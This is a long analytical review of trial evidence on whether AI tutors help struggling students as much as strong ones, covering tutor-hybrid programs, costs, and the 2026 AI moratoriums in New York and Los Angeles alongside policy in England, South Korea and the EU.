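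Gains tended to be larger for students with higher grades and SAT scores, and Contractor and Reyes say that access to AI may therefore widen learning gaps. In a March 2026 version of the paper, they described the gains as "concentrated among middle-performing students," while in the July version they emphasize the upper quarters. Both descriptions can be true. In the July version, they distinguish where gains appear in the range of final scores from which students made them, and the March wording probably described the range of final scores. If more students score at least 60%, the middle of that range has improved, but those students may have come in with good grades or poor ones.

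The 211 students split into quarters of about 53, so the margin of error on each quarter's gain is about half a standard deviation. The result for the upper quarters is therefore tentative, and differences between neighboring quarters mean very little.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, studied 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them in engineering, who spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use anything except language models, including textbooks, videos and friends. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

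The benefit did not differ reliably by students' grades or by their scores on a test before the study began. These results do not support Anand and Idan's conclusion that AI compressed inequality along traditional academic lines, because the gap between weak and strong students stays the same if both gain equally. One of their exploratory analyses points slightly the other way. Students who started with the lowest scores improved the most without ChatGPT, as expected since they had the most to learn, but that advantage was weaker with ChatGPT.

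Students gained more if they were skilled with AI, meaning they could write good prompts and filter and check the replies. Those who knew little about the topic gained a lot only if they had this skill. This fits what Dang and Nguyen call the judgement burden. But the measure is hard to interpret. Anand and Idan list it among students' self-ratings in one place, but say elsewhere that they inferred it from students' behavior. Also, the exam was about language models, so students who were good at using them may have known more about the subject.

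Dropouts add to the uncertainty. Twenty students left the group without ChatGPT before the final exam, and nine left the group with it. If the twenty were mostly weak students who had become discouraged, the scores of those who stayed would make studying without ChatGPT look better for weak students than it was.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues didn't run a trial, but compared grades in ordinary university courses before and after ChatGPT's release. They divided students into thirds by earlier performance, which they measured in six ways. Here too, the change in grades did not differ reliably between the thirds on any of the six measures. They could also rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, though these results are better evidence about grades than about learning.

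### The trials side by side

The table includes only studies that assigned the tools at random. The reading study's average effect is in percentage points because the researchers reported scores that way.

| Trial | Students and length | Comparison | Average effect | Weaker students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8, eight weeks of mathematics | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD | Gained less: 0.06 SD at 1 SD below average, 0.45 SD at 1 SD above |
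| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates, one semester | Same courses without the assistant | −0.37 SD | First-generation students lost more |
| Contractor and Reyes, Middlebury | 211 undergraduates, one session | Same task without AI | +0.27 SD | Gained less, by grades and SAT scores, but very uncertain |
| Anand and Idan, Texas A&M | 179 students, three days | Any resource except language models | About +0.35 SD | No reliable difference by grades or prior knowledge |
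| Berlin experiment | 334 university students, 25 minutes | Textbook only | +0.34 SD with the tutor throughout | Gained more if they knew less economics |
| Etkin and colleagues, online | 195 adults aged 18 to 22, one sitting | Same people without a tool | −6 to +3 points, depending on the tool | Gained more with the Socratic chatbot; little difference with the other tools when sorted by SAT score |

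Three days before they began collecting data, Etkin and colleagues registered their prediction that AI would help low scorers and harm high scorers, along with their plan to sort people by their scores on the passage they read without help. This is the clearest case of a planned subgroup finding, but it rests on the faulty comparison. Registration stops researchers from choosing a convenient analysis afterward, but it doesn't correct a flawed one. The fairer comparison, by SAT score, was a follow-up.

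Google registered its trial and planned to compare the two grades. It does not say whether it also planned the comparison by baseline score, but that comparison is an obvious one, and the result is too strong to be explained by a few extra comparisons. Google had intended to report effects for five areas of mathematics but dropped them because the test had too few questions on each. Anand and Idan say they chose their control variables in advance, which is a weaker safeguard than naming the subgroups in advance.

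### Why the trials disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably chance. In a trial that about 150 students finish, like the one at Texas A&M, the margin of error on the interaction effect is about 0.3 SD. The Sierra Leone estimate of 0.195 SD is within that margin, so the same underlying pattern could lead to different conclusions in the two trials. The Tennessee trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo has a more precise estimate of 0.013 SD, with a margin of error of 0.08. That is too small to be consistent with the Sierra Leone result, though every student in the Tennessee trial was already behind and the average gain was much smaller.

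"Weak" also refers to different kinds of students in different trials. The average SAT score in the Middlebury experiment was 1386, far above the national average. Even the lower group in the reading study tended to score above the national average. In Sierra Leone, many students could barely read English, the language of the reading test, and few of their schools had enough qualified teachers. Of the trials in the table, the Sierra Leone trial comes closest to testing struggling students in the ordinary sense, and it found the least benefit for them. The experiments that found similar or larger gains for weaker students included hardly anyone who would count as struggling in a typical school.

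Students in the middle could therefore gain most, because they have plenty to learn and know enough to ask sensible questions. Students who know almost nothing about a subject may not be able to use the answers. The Texas A&M results are weak evidence for this, since the students who started with the least knowledge got no obvious extra benefit from ChatGPT.

The subject and length of a trial probably matter too. In the short experiments, researchers deliberately picked topics that were new to most students, such as gene editing, so nobody started far behind. School mathematics, however, is cumulative. A student who can't add fractions will have trouble with ratios two weeks later, and a tutor that helps her with ratios may not teach her the fractions she missed. Over eight weeks, a stronger classmate can build on each lesson while she keeps getting stuck on fractions. A session of 25 or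 35 minutes is too short for this gap to develop. It is also too short for the novelty to wear off, which might make the results of short experiments look better for all students.

The gap widened in Sierra Leone even though teachers planned the lessons, wrote the opening prompts and helped pairs who were stuck. Teacher guidance does seem to go with a solid average gain. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, included in Contractor and Reyes's review, 759 secondary students practiced English with an AI chatbot in teacher-guided after-school sessions. They gained 0.24 SD, almost the same as the average in Sierra Leone. In Maryland, where instructors added an assistant to existing courses, students did worse. Having a teacher present may be what makes the tool useful at all, but it may not determine which students benefit most.

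Which students gain can also depend on what the comparison group does. In Sierra Leone, Gemini lessons replaced half of the ordinary ones. If weaker students depend more on a teacher explaining things at the board, they lost more from the switch. In Berlin, the comparison group read a textbook alone, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject and so was easy for a tutor to improve on.

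Results also depend on whether students had the tool during the test. Contractor and Reyes also review an experiment with 69 beginner programmers aged 10 to 17. Those who could use an AI code generator did 1.67 SD better during training, but no better than the others on a test without it right afterward. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Turkish high schools in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 0.19 SD lower on the exam than students without it. Those given a version that offered hints instead of answers scored only 0.01 SD lower.

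The same divergence appears outside trials. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After students began using generative AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their monthly closed-book exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Students chose when to start, so something else may have changed at the same time. But the fall was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest, and those who used AI but spent as long on homework as before did about as well as non-users.

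Whether students had the tool during the test cannot explain much of the disagreement in the table, since five of the six trials ended with a test that students took without it. The exception is the Maryland trial, which used course grades, and these can include homework that an assistant might help with. That help should have raised the grades of students who had the assistant, but their grades fell.

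None of these trials shows what happened between a particular weak student and the tutor. Two students in Sierra Leone who started with the same low score may have had very different conversations, and the averages combine their results. In its next trials, Google plans to link tutoring moves to individual students' results, which would show whether weaker students get worse help or get the same help but benefit less from it.

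## What teachers, human tutors and design change

The gap widened in Sierra Leone even though teachers led the lessons, so a teacher's presence does not guarantee that weaker students will gain as much as the rest. If the outcome depends on how schools use a tool, there should be cases where changing its use helped weaker students gain more. Schools could try giving these students more help than their classmates, or changing the tool so that they learn more in the same hour.

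### Tutors who go to the weaker students first

In the 2024–25 school year, Gurung and colleagues tried giving weaker students more help at one American middle school. In the fall, 635 students in grades 5 to 8 practiced mathematics on IXL, adaptive practice software without a chatbot. In the spring, university students tutored them over Zoom during two practice sessions a week. In the lower half of each grade, each tutor had four students and visited each one for about seven and a half minutes, whether or not they asked for help. In the upper half, each tutor had about ten students and came only on request, spending one to three minutes with each.

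Gurung and colleagues divided each grade at its median score on the previous year's state test. A cut-off like this lets researchers estimate an effect without assigning students at random. Students one point above and one point below the median are practically the same, so if their later results differ sharply, the most likely reason is the kind of tutoring they got. This works only close to the cut-off, so the researchers concentrated on the 287 students within 0.7 to 0.9 SD of it.

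At the cut-off, students whose tutors came to them improved slightly less than those who had to ask for help, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This result compares two ways of tutoring average students, so it doesn't show what tutoring did for the weakest, who have no similar students above the cut-off to be compared with. The estimated advantage of being visited was larger for students further below the median, but that trend could also be due to chance.

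The gains for each group come from another comparison, of the same students' growth in the fall and in the spring. The table shows their growth on MAP, a standardized test, as a multiple of what its publisher expects for their grade, so 1 is typical.

| Students | Fall, software only | Spring, with tutors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cut-off, lower half | 1.19 | 2.18 | +0.99 |
| Near the cut-off, upper half | 1.46 | 1.70 | +0.24 |
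| All students, lower half | 1.13 | 1.79 | +0.66 |
| All students, upper half | 1.66 | 1.54 | −0.12 |

Near the cut-off, growth rose by 0.61 on average, which Gurung and colleagues report as "61%". Most of the increase came from the lower half. The upper half's change could be due to chance, both near the cut-off and among all students. The lower half's extra gain met the usual standard for statistical significance among all students but fell just short of it near the cut-off.

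With software alone, the gap was widening. In the fall, when typical growth is 4 to 6 points, the upper half of all students pulled 2 to 3 points further ahead. In the spring, when typical growth is 3 or 4 points, the lower half caught up by about 1 point. That change is small on a test with a standard deviation of 13 to 18 points, but it is the reversal that the third view predicts.

The weakness is that every student got tutors in the spring, so there is no untreated group. Fall and spring also differ in other ways. Between winter and spring, average scores rose by 13 points in grade 5 and by 7 in grade 8, but by only 3 in grades 6 and 7. Tutors worked in all four grades, so something else probably contributed. The winter test is also both the end point for measuring fall growth and the starting point for spring growth. If many weaker students made little effort on it, their fall growth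 would look too low and their spring growth too high.

The gap widened on IXL's own measure. Near the cut-off, over ten weeks in each term, the upper half went from about 18 skills to 25, and the lower half from 16 to 21. Both groups spent about a quarter more time practicing. Perhaps the tutors' explanations took time that weaker students would otherwise have spent on exercises, but helped them on the MAP test. A school that looked only at the software's dashboard would have concluded that the tutoring favored its stronger students.

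An earlier year-long study by the same researchers did have a comparison group, which they matched to the tutored students instead of choosing at random. Remote tutors made no significant difference to state test scores on average, but students 1 SD below the mean gained an extra 0.15 SD. This makes the lower half's gain more believable.

### Volunteers on Zoom in Toronto

Unlike the middle-school study, a trial in Toronto's public schools used random assignment. Oreopoulos, Dong and Low (2026), in *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning*, asked teachers of grades 4 to 8 to nominate students who were falling behind on Khan Academy practice. They then randomly chose which families to offer free weekly sessions at home with a volunteer, usually a university student. The volunteers watched students work through the exercises their teacher had set and encouraged them to keep going,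 but taught no lessons of their own. Students who did not get the offer also used Khan Academy in class.

Only struggling students could get the offer, so any gain from it would narrow the gap with their classmates. The estimated gain was 0.055 SD, with a likely range from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.20. Report-card marks rose by about 0.08 SD, a borderline result, and the teachers who gave the marks knew which families they had invited.

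The trial probably delivered too little tutoring to show more. In the first year, only 45% of the students offered tutoring attended any sessions. Families had to fill in a form, open an account on an outside website and book the sessions themselves. In the second year, teachers messaged families to ask for a convenient weekly time, and the program set up a standing appointment. The share who attended at least once rose to 83%, but those who started had sessions in only about two-fifths of the weeks.

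Most of these students had not given up. They had a session in 61% of the weeks after a missed one, compared with 67% of the weeks after one they had attended. Over the year, each participant did about ten extra hours of Khan Academy practice, mostly in the sessions. Oreopoulos, Dong and Low take a range of 0.005 to 0.010 SD per hour from Eames and colleagues' study of Khan Academy, so ten hours would add 0.05 to 0.10 SD. The estimated gain for students who took part, 0.094 SD, is within that range, so the extra practice alone could account for it.

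Schools can avoid much of this loss by holding the sessions during the school day. When Oreopoulos and colleagues supervised Khan Academy practice in Indian schools, students gained more than 0.40 SD. They attribute the usual failure of such software to technical hurdles, crowded timetables and teachers' doubts about whether it works, all of which schools can address. An Italian program paired volunteer university students with disadvantaged middle-schoolers online and raised mathematics scores by about 0.2 SD, but the families had agreed to take part before the trial began.

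### Fifty problems a year in Arizona

Teachers can also decide which students get practice and on what. Goblins is a mathematics website with an AI tutor that chats, talks and draws on a shared whiteboard. In 2025–26, the Deer Valley school district in Arizona made it available to 6,000 middle-school students. Teachers chose the problems and could upload their own. The district encouraged teachers to use it with struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others ignored it.

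According to Barshay, students who solved at least two problems a week with the AI tutor Goblins, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. About half the students used it that much, including English learners and students with disabilities, whom schools often find hard to engage. The tutor could speak Spanish and six other languages and appeared as a cartoon of the student's own teacher.

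The study can't show that Goblins caused the gain. Students who solve two problems a week may be more motivated than classmates with the same earlier scores and, if so, would have done better with any kind of practice. Their teachers may differ too, since a teacher who sets problems every week and follows up on them is probably well organized in other ways.

The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. If a problem takes five minutes, 50 problems take about four hours, and few students can have practiced much longer than that, since only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week. At the Khan Academy rate, four hours would add 0.02 to 0.04 SD, so Goblins would have to be roughly three to five times as effective per hour to account for a gain of 0.11 SD. A difference that large would be surprising, even though a tutor that talks a student through each mistake may well be better than practice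 alone.

The figure is also an average for everyone who used Goblins that much, so it doesn't show whether the struggling students among them gained more than the others. The nonprofit Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomized trial. Such trials are scarce. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, only 20 of which had strong evidence of cause and effect, and none of those 20 came from American schools.

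### Materials that a person has checked

A school can spare weaker students the work of judging the AI's output, which Dang and Nguyen call the judgement burden, by having someone else check it first. In the British economics course they studied, a graduate teaching assistant checked all the AI program's study materials against the lecturer's documents, making sure the definitions matched the slides and the documents supported the quiz answers. The first drafts were usable but not good enough to release. When something was vague or irrelevant, she revised the instructions and had the program rewrite it.

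Marks in the half of the course with these materials rose by only 0.73 out of 50 compared with the year before, which could be chance. Marks in the other half fell by 1.61, and the 2.34-mark advantage is the difference between these two changes. The materials may have offset whatever lowered the other marks that year, or students may have moved revision time to the half with the materials.

The effect does look larger for the lowest-scoring students. Marks in the bottom fifth were 8.9 higher than the comparison would predict, while those in the top three-fifths hardly differed. In the half with the materials, the number of students scoring below 60%, a mark that many British employers look for, fell from 20 of 85 to 9. In the other half, it rose from 6 to 16. When Dang and Nguyen removed the weakest students of the earlier year from the data, this pattern held, but the average gain shrank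 and could have been due to chance.

But "the bottom fifth" here means the lowest fifth of marks in each year's exam, and each year had different students. Dang and Nguyen had no baseline scores, so they can't show that students who started weak gained more than those who started strong. Nobody failed the course in either year, and the average mark was about 70%, so few of these students were struggling in the ordinary sense.

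The materials were labeled as AI-generated and academically verified. Students told an interviewer that they trusted the label because they knew the assistant from their tutorials. One said, "The verification made me more critical, not less," because he could stop checking facts and ask harder questions. Dang and Nguyen warn that such a label could keep reassuring students even if the checking became careless. Human checking also suits materials better than conversation, since a person can read a study guide before a class sees it but can't approve every reply a chatbot gives to 85 students.

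### Which exercise comes next

A tutor that waits for questions depends on the student to ask good ones. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Taipei that varied the exercises instead of the chatbot. Students at ten high schools took a five-month Python programming course with the same AI tutor, which held back answers until they had made an effort. A randomly chosen half worked through exercises from easy to hard, while software picked the difficulty of each exercise for the other half.

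The software estimates how well the student is doing, how far she could get and how fast she learns. After each exercise, a language model reads her code and counts the serious attempts, ignoring those that only changed the spacing or fixed a typing error. It also rates whether her chat with the tutor was about understanding the problem or getting the answer. The software then updates its estimate, simulates many possible series of exercises, and assigns the first exercise from the series with the best simulated result.

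On a paper exam without devices, the 770 students in the main analysis scored 0.15 SD higher with the chosen exercises than with the fixed order. This analysis excludes 154 seniors, for whom the software worked for only about half of a shortened course. With them included, the gain was 0.11 SD and no longer significant.

Beginners in Python gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained 0.008 SD. Students at less selective schools also gained more (0.17 SD) than those at more selective ones (0.04 SD). Chung and colleagues suggest that their method may help bridge the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the reported significance levels imply a margin of error of about 0.27 SD on the difference between beginners and the others, which is larger than the difference itself.

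A beginner in Python is also not necessarily a struggling student. The Hechinger Report notes that all the students had volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen a college application, and that many were highly motivated and had highly educated parents. It is unclear whether the software would help students who are behind at school.

The gain most likely came from greater effort. Both groups completed about the same number of exercises, but according to The Hechinger Report, students with the chosen exercises spent about an hour on each part of the course, at least twice as long as the others. Exercises at the right level may have kept them trying. In a small pilot, harder exercises helped only students who already knew some Python, so simply making the work harder would probably have widened the gap.

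Chung and colleagues also compared methods on simulated students. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which older tutoring software uses to estimate from right and wrong answers whether a student has mastered a skill, never moved any slow learner beyond the easiest exercises. Their own method moved slow learners to harder exercises. It did nearly as well without the language model's analysis of code and chats, scoring 0.935 instead of 0.942, so most of the benefit came from its estimates of each student's learning. The older method was probably at a disadvantage because the simulated students followed the researchers' own theory of learning.

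Software can also keep students from moving on until they are ready. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practiced mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Half of each group had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and got through fewer questions. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, students with both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule had learned slightly more when tested a week later.

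That average gain doesn't show whether the weakest students benefited, but the rule does give them more practice. A student who gets nine out of ten questions right needs about four questions, on average, to get three right in a row, while a student who gets half of them right needs 14. The weaker student may learn a good deal from the extra ten, especially if the tutor explains each mistake, but they may also put her off mathematics.

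### Training models on students' mistakes

None of these changes affects how well a model reads wrong work, but training models on mistakes might. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had modest success in making silent corrections rarer by training models on false sums. Fewer silent corrections should help struggling students most, because they hand in the most wrong answers. But the experiment measured copying, and no student used the models. The improvement also mostly didn't carry over to kinds of mistakes left out of the training, so a model may need training on nearly every common kind.

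The ASSISTments records and the 101 faulty rules of *MALRULELIB* could supply many of those mistakes. The records contain children's own errors, but only the kinds that come up on one platform. The rules cover known misconceptions systematically, but a program applies a faulty rule every time, while a child may apply it only some of the time.

The Taipei software learned from students' failures in a different way. Its chatbot followed written instructions, but a separate program learned from the records of 52 pilot students to predict who would learn quickly. The program could tell a fast learner from a slow one 72% of the time when it had the language model's readings of their code and chats, and 64% of the time without them, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of serious attempts explained 14% of the variation in exam scores, while the number of all attempts explained 8%. Records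 of how students fail are therefore useful, but the software will still often mistake a slow learner for a fast one and has to correct its predictions as the student works.

### What the human part costs

AI tutoring was attractive because it promised to do without expensive human tutors, but the best evidence of extra gains for struggling students comes from programs that use them. How much this weakens that appeal depends on how much of a tutor's time each student needs. The table estimates that time from the planned sessions, excluding preparation and missed appointments.

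| Arrangement | Students per tutor | Time per week | Tutor minutes per student per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saga's daily tutoring in Chicago | 2 | 5 × 45 minutes | 112 |
| Toronto volunteers, second year | 1 | 60 minutes | 60 |
| Gurung and colleagues, lower half | 4 | 2 × 30 minutes | 15 |
| Gurung and colleagues, upper half | 10 | 2 × 30 minutes | 6 |
| Dang and Nguyen, checking materials | 85 | 30 minutes | 0.4 |

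If a tutor earns $25 an hour, 15 minutes a week costs about $225 over a 36-week school year, and Saga's arrangement costs about $1,700. Real programs cost more because they also pay for training, supervision and scheduling. A struggling student in a hybrid program needs about a seventh of the tutor time that Saga's students get. The hybrid program is far cheaper than a private tutor but costs at least twice as much as a $9-a-month chatbot.

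A trial cited by Gurung and colleagues suggests that software can take over part of a tutor's work with little loss in learning. Each tutor had four students and taught two of them at a time, alternating days, while the other two practiced on a computer. This cut costs by 30%, and students gained 0.23 SD, close to the 0.26 SD from continuous tutoring in an earlier trial. Large programs usually have smaller effects than small ones, and the average for human tutoring at the largest scale is nearer 0.15 to 0.20 SD.

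Using volunteers lowers the cost of tutoring but not the hours it takes. The Toronto program planned an hour of one-to-one time for each student, four times what the lower half of students got in the hybrid program, and it ran short of tutors during its first year. Each volunteer also had to pass a police check and attend an orientation.

A school where most students are behind faces a harder choice. If it divides a grade at the median, tutors visit only the lower half. If four out of five students are below the expected standard, three students in every ten are behind but get help only if they ask. Visiting everyone who is behind would take more tutors, and such a school is the least likely to have the money for them. Gurung and colleagues also think the weakest tenth may need more than a quarter of a tutor's attention.

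AI might help human tutors do more with each hour. Ken Koedinger, who worked on the middle-school study, told The Hechinger Report that he is using new models to alert remote tutors when a struggling student is losing focus, and that this is going better than earlier attempts. The National Student Support Accelerator describes Tutor CoPilot, which gives suggestions to the human tutor instead of the student. Students whose tutors used it were 10% more likely to pass the short tests in their mathematics sessions. Tutors could change or ignore suggestions that didn't suit the student, so someone who knew the mathematics judged the AI's advice. Passing a test at the end of a session is a weaker result than a gain on a year-end exam, and a school would still have to pay for the tutor.

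## How fast schools should adopt AI tutors

A school can give every student a chatbot within a week, but hiring tutors, training teachers and changing the timetable take months. A school that moves quickly is therefore likely to get the software without the arrangements that seem to help struggling students most. Supporters of fast adoption reply that students who are behind this year can't wait for better studies, and that richer families will use AI tutors in the meantime.

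### From a flawed tool to a wider gap

Lucy and colleagues connect their warning about rushed integration to what other researchers call a deployment-first mentality, in which developers release a system before anyone has shown that it works or is needed. They don't spell out how a flawed tool would widen a gap, but the likely steps are these:

1. A developer publishes one accuracy figure, which hides worse results on wrong answers.
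2. A district buys the tool for all its schools at once, which leaves no students without it for comparison.
3. Struggling students get more bad replies than strong ones and are less able to recognize them.
4. Teachers assume that the software is helping these students and spend their time elsewhere.
5. The next topic builds on the one the students misunderstood, so they fall further behind.
6. Scores disappoint, but the district has signed a contract and trained its staff, and nobody can tell whether the tool was to blame.

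There is good evidence on the misreading of wrong answers but little on how teachers respond. The closest is the University of Maryland's trial, where researchers suspected that the AI assistant had displaced other learning. Speed matters because of steps 2 and 6. A bad tool harms each student who uses it, however the district introduces it, but starting with a few schools harms fewer students and gives the district a way to detect the harm.

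Some American states have already spent millions of dollars on AI tutors despite weak evidence. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that New Mexico pays about $2.7 million a year for Amira, an AI tutor that listens to children read aloud, and that Iowa spent $3 million in 2024 and later added $2.5 million. North Dakota points to an evaluation in which children who used Amira more did better, but the company supplied the data and there was no comparison group. Utah's outside evaluation, which had a comparison group, found that children at risk of falling behind who used Amira as recommended did better than similar children without it, but only 249 of the 8,036 at-risk children used it that much.

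A New Mexico teacher told Jacobson that when her daughter stumbled over the word "usually," Amira spent time on its definition. The girl knew what the word meant but couldn't decode it. This is a single anecdote, and Amira's chief executive says that many independent teams have found the product effective, but overall accuracy figures can hide this kind of wrong diagnosis.

### What a year of waiting costs

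City Journal argues the opposite, that banning AI in the name of equity might increase inequality. It says that AI gives individual help to students of every background while classes are growing and teachers are burning out, and that a ban would take that help from students who have no other source of it.

Students who can't use AI on school devices can still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on their own, as the commentator Ross (2026) points out in a blog post, *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*. If better-off students have newer devices, paid subscriptions and parents who can show them how to use a chatbot well, a ban removes only the supervised use that poorer students would have had at school.

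A school that waits a year to adopt an AI tutor gives up the learning gains its students would have made with it that year. In the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy with its AI tutor, students who were behind gained about 0.06 SD over a school year, mostly from the practice. In the Sierra Leone trial, a student 1 SD below average gained a similar amount in eight weeks, and a student 1 SD above average gained about eight times as much. Based on that result, strong students lose far more than struggling ones when a school waits. Waiting would keep the gap narrower, but only by holding the strong students back.

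Waiting harms struggling students more if the school has a better plan than handing out software. The hybrid program in which tutors visited weaker students first seems to have helped those students considerably more than software alone. But that program used ordinary practice software, so a school that bans generative AI could still run it if it had the tutors, which most schools lack.

### AI use at home, by income

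American surveys from 2025 show a modest difference by income in teenagers' chatbot use. The Pew Research Center found that about six in ten teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, compared with about half of those in poorer households. Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, was about twice as common among the poorer teenagers. Many poorer teenagers therefore already use chatbots without waiting for their schools to introduce them, although the ones they use may be less useful for schoolwork.

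These figures only weakly support the case against delay. ChatGPT users are a majority of one group and about half of the other, so a school ban would not leave AI only to the rich. The argument also assumes that using AI at home helps students learn. In the study of Chinese students whose homework scores rose and exam scores fell after they began using generative AI, the drop in exam scores was concentrated among those who rushed their homework. If most home use is like that, better-off students are not pulling ahead by using chatbots more.

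RAND, a research institute, found that in autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts in the United States had given teachers training on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. Those who want faster adoption can argue that poorer students are missing guidance that richer students get, while those who want to slow down can argue that poorer districts would be the least prepared if every district adopted AI tutors now.

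Income is only a rough guide to proficiency, and neither survey measured learning. To settle the matter, researchers would need to record students' scores and home use of AI before a ban, then compare their progress with that of similar students in a district without one.

### New York City

On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a moratorium for the 2026–27 school year on generative AI tools for students, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). In high schools, up to 50,000 students may use five approved tools under a teacher's supervision. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the assistive tools they need.

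The city also turned off AI features in software that schools already used, including Amira. The loss to struggling readers is probably small if they used Amira as little as the children in the two-district reading trial did.

Explaining his reasons at a press conference, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). The Sierra Leone trial, in grades 7 and 8, is the sort of study he excluded, since Google ran it.

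New York has not asked for evidence specifically about struggling students. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, every classroom tool must pass a review of data privacy and security. The school system says it intends to add checks for algorithmic bias, equity impact and instructional effectiveness. Its published reasons for choosing the five high school tools include privacy and whether students do their own thinking, but not results for students who are behind, so a tool that misreads weak students' work could pass.

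The school system is also developing what it calls a limited evaluation plan for the five tools. The pilots could include enough students to learn from, but each student will use the tools very little. Edia, a mathematics tool, is limited to about 20 minutes a week, or 12 hours over a school year, which would add about 0.06 SD at the rate researchers found for Khan Academy practice. If the city compared 10,000 students who used Edia with 10,000 who didn't, the margin of error on the difference in gains between weaker and stronger students would also be about 0.06 SD, and larger once the city allowed for students sharing classes and teachers. The city would miss a widening gap unless it were as big as the whole expected gain. High schools apply to take part, so those with keen teachers may be overrepresented.

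*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that a coalition of parents, teachers and students welcomed the policy but wants a longer pause and criticized the lack of metrics for evaluating tools. Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, had also asked for a halt to new contracts. Mamdani said one year would give the city time to evaluate the policy, which it could then extend or amend. An advisory group of students, parents, teachers and experts will report in April 2027.

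The city may struggle to tell what the moratorium changed. Officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using before it, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

### Los Angeles

Hours after New York's announcement, the Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI for the 2026–27 school year on the devices it gives its roughly 378,000 students. Before the block, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking a course in digital citizenship. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction would last while the district reviewed instructional use and safeguards, and did not mention evidence about any group of students. A committee will send recommendations to the school board by the end of the school year. The committee's next meeting is on December 9, 2026, and its last is in April, according to LAist's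 *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). In November, LAist's *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (2026) reported that the district would also survey parents, students and staff.

In Los Angeles, people have used equity to argue both for and against technology in schools. When parents complained about school laptops and tablets, then-superintendent Alberto Carvalho defended providing the devices as a matter of equity and called the complaints "newly informed privilege," according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*.

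Both districts have banned AI before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, but New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it by May, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. No rigorous research on AI use by American school students existed at the time, so trials can't have guided those decisions. Reversing course may be harder now. Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition if either district loosens its rules, and Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago are signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

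### England, South Korea and the European Union

The British government is moving more slowly than most American states have. In January 2026, it announced plans for AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in England, aged about 13 to 16, and said the tools would reach schools by the end of 2027. It promised to develop them with teachers and test them in schools first.

Pupils will qualify because of their family background, not low scores. If they learn more with the tools, the gap between poorer and richer pupils should narrow. But many disadvantaged pupils do well at school, and if they gained most, as stronger pupils did in Sierra Leone, the gap between strong and weak disadvantaged pupils would widen. Trials that reported only the average gain for disadvantaged pupils would miss this.

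South Korea tried to adopt AI tutors fastest. Its education ministry planned to make AI textbooks, which adjust exercises to each student's level, compulsory in some grades and subjects from March 2025. After parents and teachers objected, the ministry let schools choose for the first year, and about a third adopted them. In August 2025, the National Assembly removed their legal status as textbooks and made them optional supplementary material. Officials had checked the books' content and technical standards, but these checks couldn't show whether slower learners would catch up. A trial in a few hundred schools, with results broken down by students' earlier scores, would have taken a year or two and given both sides better evidence.

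The European Union regulates the product instead of the school. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, treats some educational AI systems as high-risk, including those that decide admissions or evaluate what students have learned, even if the evaluation only determines what they study next. An AI tutor that grades an answer and picks the next exercise would probably count as high-risk, while a chatbot that only answers questions might not.

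Developers of high-risk systems have to tell buyers how accurate the systems are and, when appropriate, how well they work for the specific groups they are meant for. This is the closest any of these authorities has come to requiring evidence on struggling students. But the law doesn't name proficiency as a way of grouping people, and "when appropriate" gives developers room to leave this information out. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

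### Fifty-two studies out of 1,686

Officials deciding how fast to adopt AI tutors can consult much more research than they could a year ago. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review that Stanford researchers published in November, found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in the March 2026 edition. Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 1,686 papers in the Hub's collection at the end of June, compared with 818 for the March edition.

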